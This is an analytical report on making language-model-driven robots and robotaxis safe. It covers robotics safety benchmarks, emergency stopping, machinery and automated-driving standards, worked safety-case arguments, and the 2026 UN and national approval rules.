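| Model | Followed safety instructions | Human proximity test (1 meter) |
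|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |

Utomo concludes that ER 1.6 followed safety constraints less than half the time. However, *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026), which introduced that model in April, reported very high accuracy on written safety instructions. The July test was therefore probably harder or scored differently, and the jump from 47.2% to 97.9% may exaggerate the improvement. Opus 5, which is not a specialized robotics model, came within two points of ER 2 at following instructions but did much worse on the proximity test.

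Another limitation of injury reports as a source of test questions is that they describe how people get hurt now, and robots may hurt people in new ways. Single scenes also leave out dangers that develop over several steps. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with 540 tasks that unfold over time, alongside 1,092 that test a single moment.

### Noticing a failure in time

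Many VLAs produce a "chunk" of future actions from one observation of the scene, as Li and colleagues explain in their survey of VLA safety. If a chunk contains 50 actions and the robot performs 50 a second, the robot could be acting on an image that is a second old, and a bowl can slip in much less time than that.

*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a robot system that performs only the first part of each chunk before looking again. If it performed ten of the 50 actions, it would look every fifth of a second, but the model would have to run five times as often. When a monitor detects an abnormal result, the system pauses the remaining actions and a slower reasoning model reviews what happened. The robot resumes only after it has verified the recovery.

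Monitors that read a VLA's internal signals can raise an alarm quickly, but a high anomaly score doesn't explain what went wrong. A planner that watches the video may be able to explain it. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, say their model can catch spills, slips and misalignments during a task. Utomo lists it as 82.4% accurate at judging from video whether a task succeeded, compared with 81.0% for Opus 5 and 76.0% for ER 1.6.

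Suppose ER 2 supervised 100 attempts to pick something up from the floor, and its errors were equally common for successes and failures. About 54 attempts would fail, and ER 2 would mistake about ten of those for successes. Those mistakes could matter a great deal if the object were broken glass rather than a sock.

The planner is less reliable at judging how far along a task is. When Hansen and Xu divided progress into five bands, ER 2 chose the right band for 57.4% of video frames, compared with 20% for guessing. It was better at finding the moment when something happened, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. One of their examples is knowing when to stop pouring coffee. If coffee flows at 50 milliliters a second, stopping 0.96 seconds late would add about 48 milliliters, enough to overfill a small cup.

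Simulated tests can also make recovery look easier than it is. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, points out that resetting a simulation after each attempt doesn't show that a robot can recover physically. In a real kitchen, spilled soup stays on the floor, and the robot may have to walk through it.

### When cutting the power is the hazard

Machine-safety engineers distinguish between cutting a machine's power immediately, slowing it to a stop before cutting the power, and stopping it with the power still on. Cutting the power is usually the safe choice for a factory press, but the effect on a robot depends on what the robot is doing.

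| Situation | Likely effect of cutting power | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| A humanoid standing near a person | It falls and may hit them | Stand still or kneel, then cut power |
| An arm pouring from a kettle | Its brakes lock and the water keeps flowing | Tip the kettle upright and set it down |
| A gripper holding a hot dish | It may drop the dish | Put the dish down before letting go |
| An arm pressing someone's hand against a table | Its brakes lock and the hand stays trapped | Release the pressure and back away |

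A falling humanoid robot can be dangerous. When a stiff, uniform pole of length *L* topples from upright, its top hits the floor at a speed of √(3gL), or about 7 meters per second for a pole 1.7 meters tall. A humanoid of that height would bend and might catch itself, but it could hit anyone standing within about 1.7 meters. If it cut its power because someone had come within one meter, that person would be close enough to be hit.

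A humanoid therefore needs working motors, sensors and balance software during an emergency. This is a problem for a Simplex design, which depends on a safe controller simple enough to verify. Braking a car to a stop is simple compared with keeping a humanoid upright on a wet floor after someone has bumped into it.

However, the team can prepare for many of these cases without predicting the whole situation. The right way to stop depends mainly on whether the robot is balancing, what it is holding and what it is touching. There are far fewer combinations of these than scenes in a home, so engineers can design and test a response to each combination in advance. The robot still has to interpret the wider scene to make choices such as where to put the hot dish.

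Google DeepMind has tried using its planner, ER 2, to decide when a robot should stop. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear. The company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which describes an earlier model with a similar ability, warns that it is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

Machinery standards grade safety functions by reliability, and a common middle grade requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. If a person came within a meter of the robot ten times an hour and ER 2 missed 7% of those approaches, matching its error rate in the proximity test, it would fail 0.7 times an hour, about 700,000 times the limit. This comparison is rough, because some of the test errors may be false alarms and the model could detect a person in the next image after missing them in the last. But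 even a 0.1% miss rate would produce failures at 10,000 times the limit.

Utomo also notes that ER 2's streaming service accepts only one image a second. Between two images, a person walking at 1.4 meters per second could go from more than two meters away from a robot to within one meter of it. A manufacturer would do better to rely on a certified laser scanner to detect people and use the language model as an additional check.

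### Which rules apply

The main rules divide robots by where they work and how they move.

| Rule | What it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their installation | 2025 edition in force |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots, a type of service robot | 2014 edition listed as current in September |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that must actively balance | Committee draft |
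| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Machinery sold in the EU | Applies from January 20, 2027 |

No published standard fully covers a humanoid robot in a warehouse. BSI explains that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around, ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial sites, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that must balance. ISO 25785-1, which is still a draft, should fill this gap. It covers robots that could become unstable without power, whether they move on legs, on wheels or by other means. In March 2026, DIN, the German standards body, began a project to adopt it as a European standard.

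The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It also leaves out dangerous loads such as molten metal and acids. A second part will cover how a company installs and uses the robots. For home robots, ISO refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482. The current edition of that standard was published years before language models could plan a robot's work. But Eide and Holt report that the company 1X is already shipping a two-legged home robot, NEO.

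More broadly, Eide and Holt criticize these standards for testing physical behavior, such as collision forces and emergency stops, but not whether a robot recognizes the limits of its authority. A robot could therefore pass the tests and still put the soft toy on the stove.

The EU regulation deals with machine learning more directly. It applies to machines placed on the market from January 20, 2027, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation* by BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety. Under the regulation, an outside body must assess six categories of higher-risk products, according to the European Parliament's summary. One category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* adds that machines with such safety systems built in are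 also covered.

It is unclear whether a model that is frozen, meaning it stops learning before the robot goes on sale, counts as "self-evolving." Nemko's *EU Machinery Regulation* treats any AI system that performs a safety function as subject to the stricter procedure. Intertek (2025) argues that the model evolves during training and that this shows up in the machine's later behavior, so most machine-learning safety components would need outside assessment. Both companies sell testing services and would benefit from this reading. "Self-evolving" more naturally means that the behavior keeps changing after training, which would exclude a frozen model. Until regulators or courts decide, a manufacturer that relies on a frozen model for safety would be wise to plan for an outside assessment. A safety component that keeps learning in the customer's home would be covered under either reading.

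### Is the planner a safety function?

A safety function is roughly a function whose failure immediately makes a machine more dangerous. Whether a language-model planner performs one depends on what the manufacturer relies on it to do. If the planner only chooses which dish to wash next, while certified hardware limits the robot's speed and force and detects people, it probably does not. If the manufacturer's risk assessment assumes that the planner will stop the robot when a person approaches, the planner performs a safety function, even if the manufacturer does not call it one.

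Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) prohibits using the model for safety-critical work, including in settings where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure people or damage property. Read broadly, this prohibition could rule out using the model in a robot that cooks on a stove.

Semantic hazards are the hardest case. A laser scanner can detect a person without the planner's help, but it can't recognize that a soft toy will burn or that a guest is allergic to peanuts. Engineers can deal with some of these dangers separately. For example, a heat sensor in the robot's hand can stop it from releasing anything except cookware above a hot surface, although the robot still needs a way to recognize cookware. The planner may be the only protection against dangers that nobody listed, but its developer doesn't offer it as a safety system, and it is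 far less reliable than the standards require such a system to be. A manufacturer can rely less on the planner by limiting the robot's tasks, such as letting it carry cold food but not use the stove.

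## Building the safety case and getting it approved

A manufacturer that keeps its robot away from the stove must still use a safety case to convince someone else that this limit is enough. For carmakers, new UN rules make this document central to approval.

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe on these streets", and a context that lists the conditions under which the claim should hold. Smaller claims support the top claim, and evidence supports each smaller claim. Engineers often draw this argument as a tree of boxes in Goal Structuring Notation. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), the notation shows how an argument fits together but gives little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough. One remedy is to write a "defeater" next to each claim, which is an objection that would defeat the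 claim.

### A short case for an imaginary robotaxi

Suppose a company runs robotaxis in one city, on roads with speed limits up to 40 mph. A conventional planner drives the cars. When a monitor flags an unfamiliar scene, the car slows down and queries a vision-language model (VLM), which can return one of five commands: slow down, stop, take another route, ask a remote agent, or follow an officer's signal. Only the last command can let the car do something the planner would otherwise not allow, such as passing a red light.

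The top claim is that the car poses no unreasonable risk in scenes its developers did not plan for. To make this measurable, the company promises fewer than one serious crash per 100 million miles in such scenes, about 5% of the rate for human drivers in Waymo's comparison. The context lists the city, the roads and weather, the exact versions of the planner and the VLM, and the number of remote agents on duty.

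| Claim | Evidence | Objection that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Role:** the VLM can only give the five commands, and each one expires | Code review; tests with nonsense, late and contradictory answers | A command on the list is dangerous in some scene |
| **Detection:** the car recognizes unfamiliar scenes in time | Detection rates on whole types of scene that developers left out of training | The scene looks ordinary and only its meaning has changed |
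| **Fallback:** the car can always reach a safe stop while it waits for the VLM | Stopping-distance proofs; tests with deliberately bad commands | The stopping place is unsafe, or the whole fleet stops at once |
| **Reasoning:** the VLM's commands depend on the reasons it writes | Tests that edit the reasons or erase objects from the video | The command stays the same when the reason changes |
| **Remaining risk:** serious crashes stay below the target | Records of how cars handled each new type of scene the first time | One cause blinds the monitor and the VLM together |

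The claim about the VLM's role is the easiest to support, because engineers can inspect the software that accepts the commands. But even a short list can include a dangerous one, such as "stop" on a railroad crossing, so the hazard analysis has to cover all five commands.

The detection claim probably fails as written. In the SENSE-VAD test of scenes with a changed meaning, even the best detector did little better than guessing. An honest company would narrow the claim to scenes that look unfamiliar. The case would then no longer cover an officer at a green light, so the company would have to change the car. It might have the VLM check every second for people directing traffic, even when the monitor has flagged nothing. Finding this gap while writing the case is much cheaper than finding it after launch.

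The company can prove the fallback's stopping distances with formulas like those in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, but showing that the car will stop somewhere safe is much harder. For example, a Waymo in Atlanta pulled over in a church parking lot that would have passed most checks on a dry day.

If an engineer reverses the VLM's written reason and the command stays the same, the written reasons are not evidence of how the system will behave in new scenes, and the company should drop the reasoning claim. The rest of the safety case should be strong enough without that claim, because the link between words and actions varied widely between versions of Alpamayo.

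### Trusting the model or tolerating its mistakes

A company can argue that its VLM reasons well enough for scenes nobody anticipated, or that the car stays safe even when the VLM reasons badly. The amount of evidence it needs depends heavily on the argument it chooses.

Suppose the imaginary fleet drives two million miles a week and meets 200 unfamiliar scenes, or one every 10,000 miles. To stay below one serious crash per 100 million miles, it can have a serious crash in at most one unfamiliar scene in 10,000. If the safety case depends on the VLM choosing safe actions in these scenes, then by the rule of three the company needs 30,000 of them without a serious crash. That would take almost three years, during which the company could not change the VLM.

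If the company argues that the car tolerates bad advice, it can split the target into two limits. The VLM may give a dangerous command in up to 1% of unfamiliar scenes, provided that the rest of the car prevents a serious crash in all but 1% of those cases. To support the first limit, the company needs 300 unfamiliar scenes without a dangerous command, which takes about a week and a half of driving. To support the second, engineers can deliberately send the car 300 dangerous commands, on a track or in a simulator, and check that none causes a serious crash. Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the company can be at least 90% confident in both together.

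This shortcut works because engineers can produce bad advice whenever they like, but they can't produce scenes that nobody has thought of. However, the two limits multiply only if the rest of the car copes as well with the VLM's real mistakes as with the staged ones. In a staged test the cameras are usually working. If a tenth of the VLM's real mistakes come from a problem that also defeats the safety layer, the chance of a serious crash in an unfamiliar scene is

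0.01 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0011,

or about one in 900, which is 11 times the target. To measure this overlap directly, the company would need to observe the VLM's real mistakes. At two a week, collecting 300 of them would take almost three years, as long as the argument it was trying to avoid. It can speed this up by testing in conditions that might affect everything at once, such as fog and low sun, but only for causes it has thought of.

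Tolerating mistakes also doesn't work when the danger depends on what a scene means, as at the Los Angeles arrest, because the safety layer checks only distances and speeds. For scenes like this, the company has to claim something about the VLM's judgment, but it can at least make the claim narrow enough to test, unlike "the VLM has common sense." For example, engineers can test the claim "the VLM can tell whether an officer is waving at this car" with actors on a closed road, thousands of times if necessary.

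The sensible safety case therefore uses both arguments. It relies on the safety layer for everything that can be described in terms of distance and speed, and on the VLM only for a few judgments that the company has tested separately.

### Patterns for a car that takes instructions

Yu and colleagues, who examined the hazards of spoken instructions to the research model SimLingo, also published RAISE, a method for turning such an analysis into a safety case. It provides two reusable templates, one for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts safe ones. Each template splits its claim by driving situation, such as an intersection or a lane change, and has blanks for the details of a particular system. An engineer fills in the blanks, divides the claims until they are small enough to support, and attaches evidence to each.

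The templates would fit into the imaginary robotaxi's safety case as an extra branch covering passengers' requests. They would not help with the officer or the flood, because no passenger gives an instruction about those.

The published procedure also has a weakness in that no step requires the engineer to look for evidence against a claim. It has a general step for refining the case, and Yu and colleagues invite analysts to repair gaps in the templates. But for each of the smallest claims, the engineer has to look for suitable support in the system's existing documents, and someone who searches a developer's own documents for support will usually find some.

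The claim in the example case is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, and the stated context is the CARLA driving simulator, with a camera as the sensor and with vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly. Stating this context is honest, but it limits the claim a great deal. Real pedestrians react to the car, and an officer's movements are not random. To reuse the case on a road, a company would have to show that results in CARLA predict how the real car behaves, that the model responds fast enough on the car's own computer, and that it handles real passengers who mumble or change their minds. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and hostile instructions, conflicting sensor data and uncertainty to future work. Their suggestion that the method can already give clear guidance to companies like Waymo seems premature.

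### The UN rules of June 2026

On June 24, 2026, the vehicle-rules forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and accept each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is similar but is for countries under a separate agreement, including the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US as supporters.

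Both texts rely more on a company's safety management, its safety case and its monitoring after launch than on tests with a pass mark, as one of the drafting group's chairs explained in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group, quotes the January draft of the global regulation section by section in its comments to NHTSA. Most changes to the draft of Regulation 185 between April and June corrected numbering or filled in blanks, but some amended the requirements on fallback and data recording (UNECE, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026).

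#### A competent and careful driver

The central requirement is that the ADS drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver" and create no unreasonable risk. This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. If careful drivers had half the average death rate, a company would need 550 million miles without a death to show that its cars were no worse than careful drivers, instead of the 275 million needed for average drivers. The comparisons by Waymo and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety used ordinary drivers, so they don't show whether Waymo meets the UN standard.

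UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets manufacturers choose how to apply the careful-driver concept, though they should explain how they do so. No single approach counts as better than the others. A manufacturer can compare the car with a model of a reference driver or check whether the car behaves as a careful driver would. Checking behavior seems more practical for unforeseen situations, because nobody has human crash statistics for them, but most people can say what a careful driver would do at a flooded underpass.

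The Alliance objects that nobody can measure the standard, and recommends using the absence of unreasonable risk instead for now. Consumer Reports (2026), the US consumer organization, also says a comparison with a hypothetical driver isn't enough, but it wants objective criteria that a regulator can enforce. Its remedy is better, because "unreasonable risk" is no easier to measure than "careful".

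#### Duties in an emergency

The draft covers normal driving, critical situations and system failures. It requires that the car's driving "shall not cause collisions" and that the car try to reduce the severity of any collision it can't avoid. The Alliance calls the ban on causing collisions unachievable because sensors have limits and other people are unpredictable. But this ban is much weaker than a ban on all collisions, and Mobileye already designs its safety formulas with that goal. The main difficulty is determining who caused a collision.

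After a crash, the car must stay where it is unless a "road safety agent" directs it to move. This rule would have prohibited the maneuver in which the Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. But to apply the exception, the car has to recognize who counts as a safety agent and understand what that person wants. Developers hope a VLM can make this kind of judgment.

#### Audits, tests and the safety case

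The manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of procedures for handling risk from development until the last car is off the road. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the system includes regular independent audits, internal and external. The Alliance complains that the draft doesn't specify how often audits must happen or what qualifications an auditor needs.

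The safety case must consist of claims, arguments and evidence. The evidence must combine simulation, track tests and real driving, and the company must show that its simulator is credible. An authority can then choose to run its own confirmatory tests. The draft requires an independent review of the case but doesn't specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. The Alliance wants to allow reviewers from a separate part of the company, partly to protect trade secrets.

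#### Unforeseen events and the edge of the design domain

The draft calls for manufacturers to address "reasonably foreseeable" situations in their scenarios. The Alliance objects that unless the draft specifies how many scenarios are enough, the space to test is infinite. The draft does lack such a number, but with any fixed number, companies would be tempted to stop looking for more scenarios once they reached it.

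The duty to test foreseeable scenarios doesn't cover unforeseeable events. The general duties still require the car to detect and respond to relevant objects and events, whether or not anyone listed them. A company can therefore meet its testing duty and still have a car that breaks the rules when something unforeseen happens, such as a water main bursting.

The company also has to describe the operational design domain (ODD), including the roads, weather, lighting and traffic. When the car reaches the edge of the ODD, it has to handle the transition safely, if necessary by reaching a minimal risk condition. This works when the car can detect the edge, such as a city boundary, but it failed in Atlanta's sudden flood.

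The guidance also leaves for later the cases where a car's choice of stopping place contributes to a collision, which matters for the church parking lot. Text about that choice was removed in July 2026 from an example of a failed fallback, with an agreement to return to such cases, according to the document register GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

#### What the rules ask of AI

The rules are meant to be technology-neutral, and the global regulation does not mandate any particular technology. The same duties apply to a VLM and to a hand-written program, so a company can't escape a duty by changing its software. However, regulators get little guidance on evidence specific to language models, such as evidence of whether the reasons a model writes affect its driving.

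Several governments are considering further measures. In October 2026, Japan proposed a process for considering rules on "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Its paper notes that it is hard to see how such a model decides, to reproduce its behavior and to find the cause of an accident. The Netherlands proposed auditing how companies manage their AI instead of testing particular models. The UK and its vehicle-approval agency looked at approving an ADS separately from the car. A supplier could then have its system assessed once for many vehicles, but their paper warns that the supplier might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. Carmakers that license a language model already have both problems.

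The group responsible for any changes was due to hold its first meeting in The Hague from December 7 to 11, 2026, and has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals.

#### When the rules take effect

Regulation 185 will take effect around January 30, 2027, unless more than a fifth of member countries object. The United Nations (2026) notified them on July 30 that they had six months to do so. UN News had reported in June that the framework would enter into force in about a month, which was too early for Regulation 185. Even once it takes effect, the regulation won't put driverless cars on the road by itself, because countries still have to issue approvals (electrive, *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

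The global regulation exists once the forum votes for it, but each country must then decide how much of it to put into national law (NHTSA, *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). The guidance for both texts adds no duties of its own (UNECE, *ADS*, 2026), and UNECE expects to vote on that guidance in March 2027 (*Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026).

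### Four routes to the road

| Place | Before launch | State of the rules in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicle; state rules vary, and some require permits | Federal guidance on ADS is voluntary and under revision |
| United Kingdom | The government authorizes the vehicle under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Detailed regulations still to come |
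| European Union | An authority tests and approves the type of vehicle | EU rules on ADS in force; UN Regulation 185 due in January 2027 |
| China | The vehicle must meet a mandatory national standard | Applies to new types from July 1, 2027, and to all types a year later |

**United States.** A US manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and NHTSA investigates if something goes wrong. Those standards must be objective and measurable, which is easier to achieve for braking distance than for how a vehicle interprets an officer's gesture. The Alliance says NHTSA has no legal power to review safety cases before launch, and quotes the agency as saying that the data and methods for ADS performance standards "do not yet exist".

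NHTSA's research has so far dealt mainly with the easier problem of how existing standards apply to unusual vehicle designs. Its *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) covers 81 of these standards. Solving this problem would help a company certify a car without a steering wheel but would not show that the car drives well. On July 31, 2026, the agency began updating its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs lists possible chapters on safety cases, emergency responders, work zones and remote assistance. Recent failures by Waymo and Zoox show that all four are necessary. The comment period runs until July 31, 2027, so the agency probably won't publish a final version soon.

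The states have more immediate power. Under NHTSA's older guidance, the federal government regulates the vehicle, and the states regulate the driver and the vehicle's operation. This division doesn't work for a driverless car because the driver is part of the vehicle. California could bar Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 without first proving a defect in the car. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February, would replace much of this state-by-state system with a federal one, according to Sidley. Consumer Reports wants states and localities to keep their powers because their officials deal directly with first responders and school zones.

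**United Kingdom.** British law also uses the standard of a careful and competent driver. Before the Automated Vehicles Act, the law commissions also considered requiring vehicles to be safer than the average human driver, or as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident. According to the Scottish Law Commission's account of the consultation, some people thought all three standards were too low. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to shape the technical requirements for approval, while the Act adds licensing for operators and supervision of cars in use.

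The European Union already requires manufacturers to supplement ordinary tests with documents showing that an automated driving system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its life. A 2026 amendment added specifications for automated valet parking.

The EU's AI Act affects cars and robots differently. As passed in 2024, it treats an AI safety component as high-risk if the product it belongs to needs an outside assessment. The Act's requirements for high-risk AI, including those on data, record-keeping and human oversight, apply directly to machinery, which includes many robots. They don't apply directly to cars, but the European Commission must take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules. A carmaker therefore answers to the vehicle-approval authority, while a robot maker could face both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying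 and simplifying the high-risk rules, so a robot maker has to check which version applies when its product goes on sale.

China's standard, GB 44721:2026, covers cars, buses and trucks at automation levels 3 and 4, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Chinese officials told the UN forum that their rules build on the draft global regulation but add more detailed provisions. The extra detail makes the rules easier to test against, but it risks fixing in law a list of situations that someone anticipated.

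A company could use much of the same safety case in all four places. The important difference is whether anyone outside the company can reject it before the cars carry passengers. An authority can do so in the EU, but in the US the company doesn't have to show it to any federal regulator.

### When an update or a flood reopens the argument

A safety case describes a particular version of the car, and carmakers change their software often. Suppose the imaginary robotaxi company retrains its VLM to recognize hand signals better. The claim about the VLM's role still holds, because the same software accepts only five commands. The fallback claim also holds, as long as the new VLM isn't slower. But the company has to repeat its tests of the VLM's reasoning and can no longer rely on its old record of first encounters. A case that depends mostly on the safety layer therefore needs less new evidence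 after each change to the model.

Regulators have not settled how large a change must be before they review the safety case again. The UN group lists update thresholds as future work. The Dutch proposal to audit AI management would avoid new approvals for model updates, and the Alliance warns that heavy documentation can slow improvements. That concern is fair, because slow approval can leave a known defect on the road. But the Waymo update behind the school-bus violations caused harm through a separate feature, so letting companies skip review for changes that seem small could have allowed it to be released unreviewed.

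Events on the road should also reopen the case. A company can prepare for this by writing down, for each claim, what it would have to see to stop believing it. Waymo's recent history supplies examples:

| Event | Claim it contradicts |
|---|---|
| A car slows for deep water in San Antonio and drives on | A car that detects a hazard responds safely |
| Atlanta floods before any weather alert | Weather controls keep cars out of floods |
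| A remote agent wrongly says a school bus isn't one | Remote agents' answers are reliable |
| Requests pile up during the San Francisco blackout | Enough remote agents are available |

When a claim fails, the company has to restrict the cars until it has a new argument, and the restriction needs evidence too. Waymo's flood restriction, itself a claim, lasted about a month. The UN group has begun to consider what a car should do when expected remote help doesn't come.

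The UN rules require companies to report critical events quickly and broader trends periodically. The definitions in the draft rely partly on whether someone needed medical attention or a vehicle needed towing. The Alliance thinks these definitions would cover too much, such as an incident after which someone buys a bandage. They also miss many failures in unforeseen situations, where nobody is hurt and no vehicle needs towing. Guidance on reporting operational problems might cover some of these failures.

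Companies can also track near misses. A European Commission paper in the GlobalAutoRegs register tested such measures on US driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This measure is useful for ordinary crashes, but a Waymo can illegally pass a school bus while keeping plenty of distance from every vehicle around it. A company therefore needs separate measures for broken rules and misread instructions. It should also save the VLM's inputs, answers and response times, because without them nobody can tell which claim in the safety case failed.

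In the US, Consumer Reports wants crash reports to include whether the car was outside its ODD, whether it was using remote assistance and how many miles the fleet had driven. NHTSA has instead been reducing the reporting burden on companies, and in 2026 it asked to renew its reporting rules in a streamlined form.

### The seller writes the argument

In 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance plane caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The plane had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry concluded in 2009 that the people responsible had treated it as paperwork and had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

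A robotaxi company has the same temptation and a stronger motive, because it has spent billions of dollars on the car before it writes the final version of the safety case. It also chooses the target, the scenarios, the simulator and often the reviewer. The document can mislead even if nobody lies, because engineers who set out to show that a car is safe will look for reasons to believe it, and a regulator who reads 1,000 pages of them may not notice what is missing. Language models make this worse, since sensible-sounding reasoning traces are persuasive even if they had no effect on the driving. Consumer Reports warns that without independent evaluation, a safety case could become an "unreviewed self-attestation".

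Defenders of safety cases can reply that every other kind of evidence also comes mostly from the seller. A company that only has to pass a fixed test can build the car to pass it, and no fixed test covers a situation that nobody foresaw. With a safety case, the company at least has to make specific claims that others can challenge. If Waymo had published the claim that its weather controls would keep cars out of floods, any meteorologist could have asked whether they would work in a sudden downpour.

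This reply is convincing only if a reviewer can challenge the claims. The reviewer needs the raw evidence as well as the argument, enough expertise to find what is missing, and the power to keep the car off the road. The Alliance says no government yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft requires, and gives this as a reason not to require approval before launch. It could equally be a reason to launch more slowly while governments hire qualified reviewers.

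The Alliance also wants legal protection for internal safety analyses. In the US, people who sue a carmaker can obtain its internal documents, so an engineer's serious written objection to the safety case may be used as evidence against the company. Full protection would make it harder for injured people to find out what a company knew. But if there is no protection, companies have a reason to leave out the column of objections, which regulators most need to read. One compromise would be to protect an objection only if the company gave it to the regulator before the crash.
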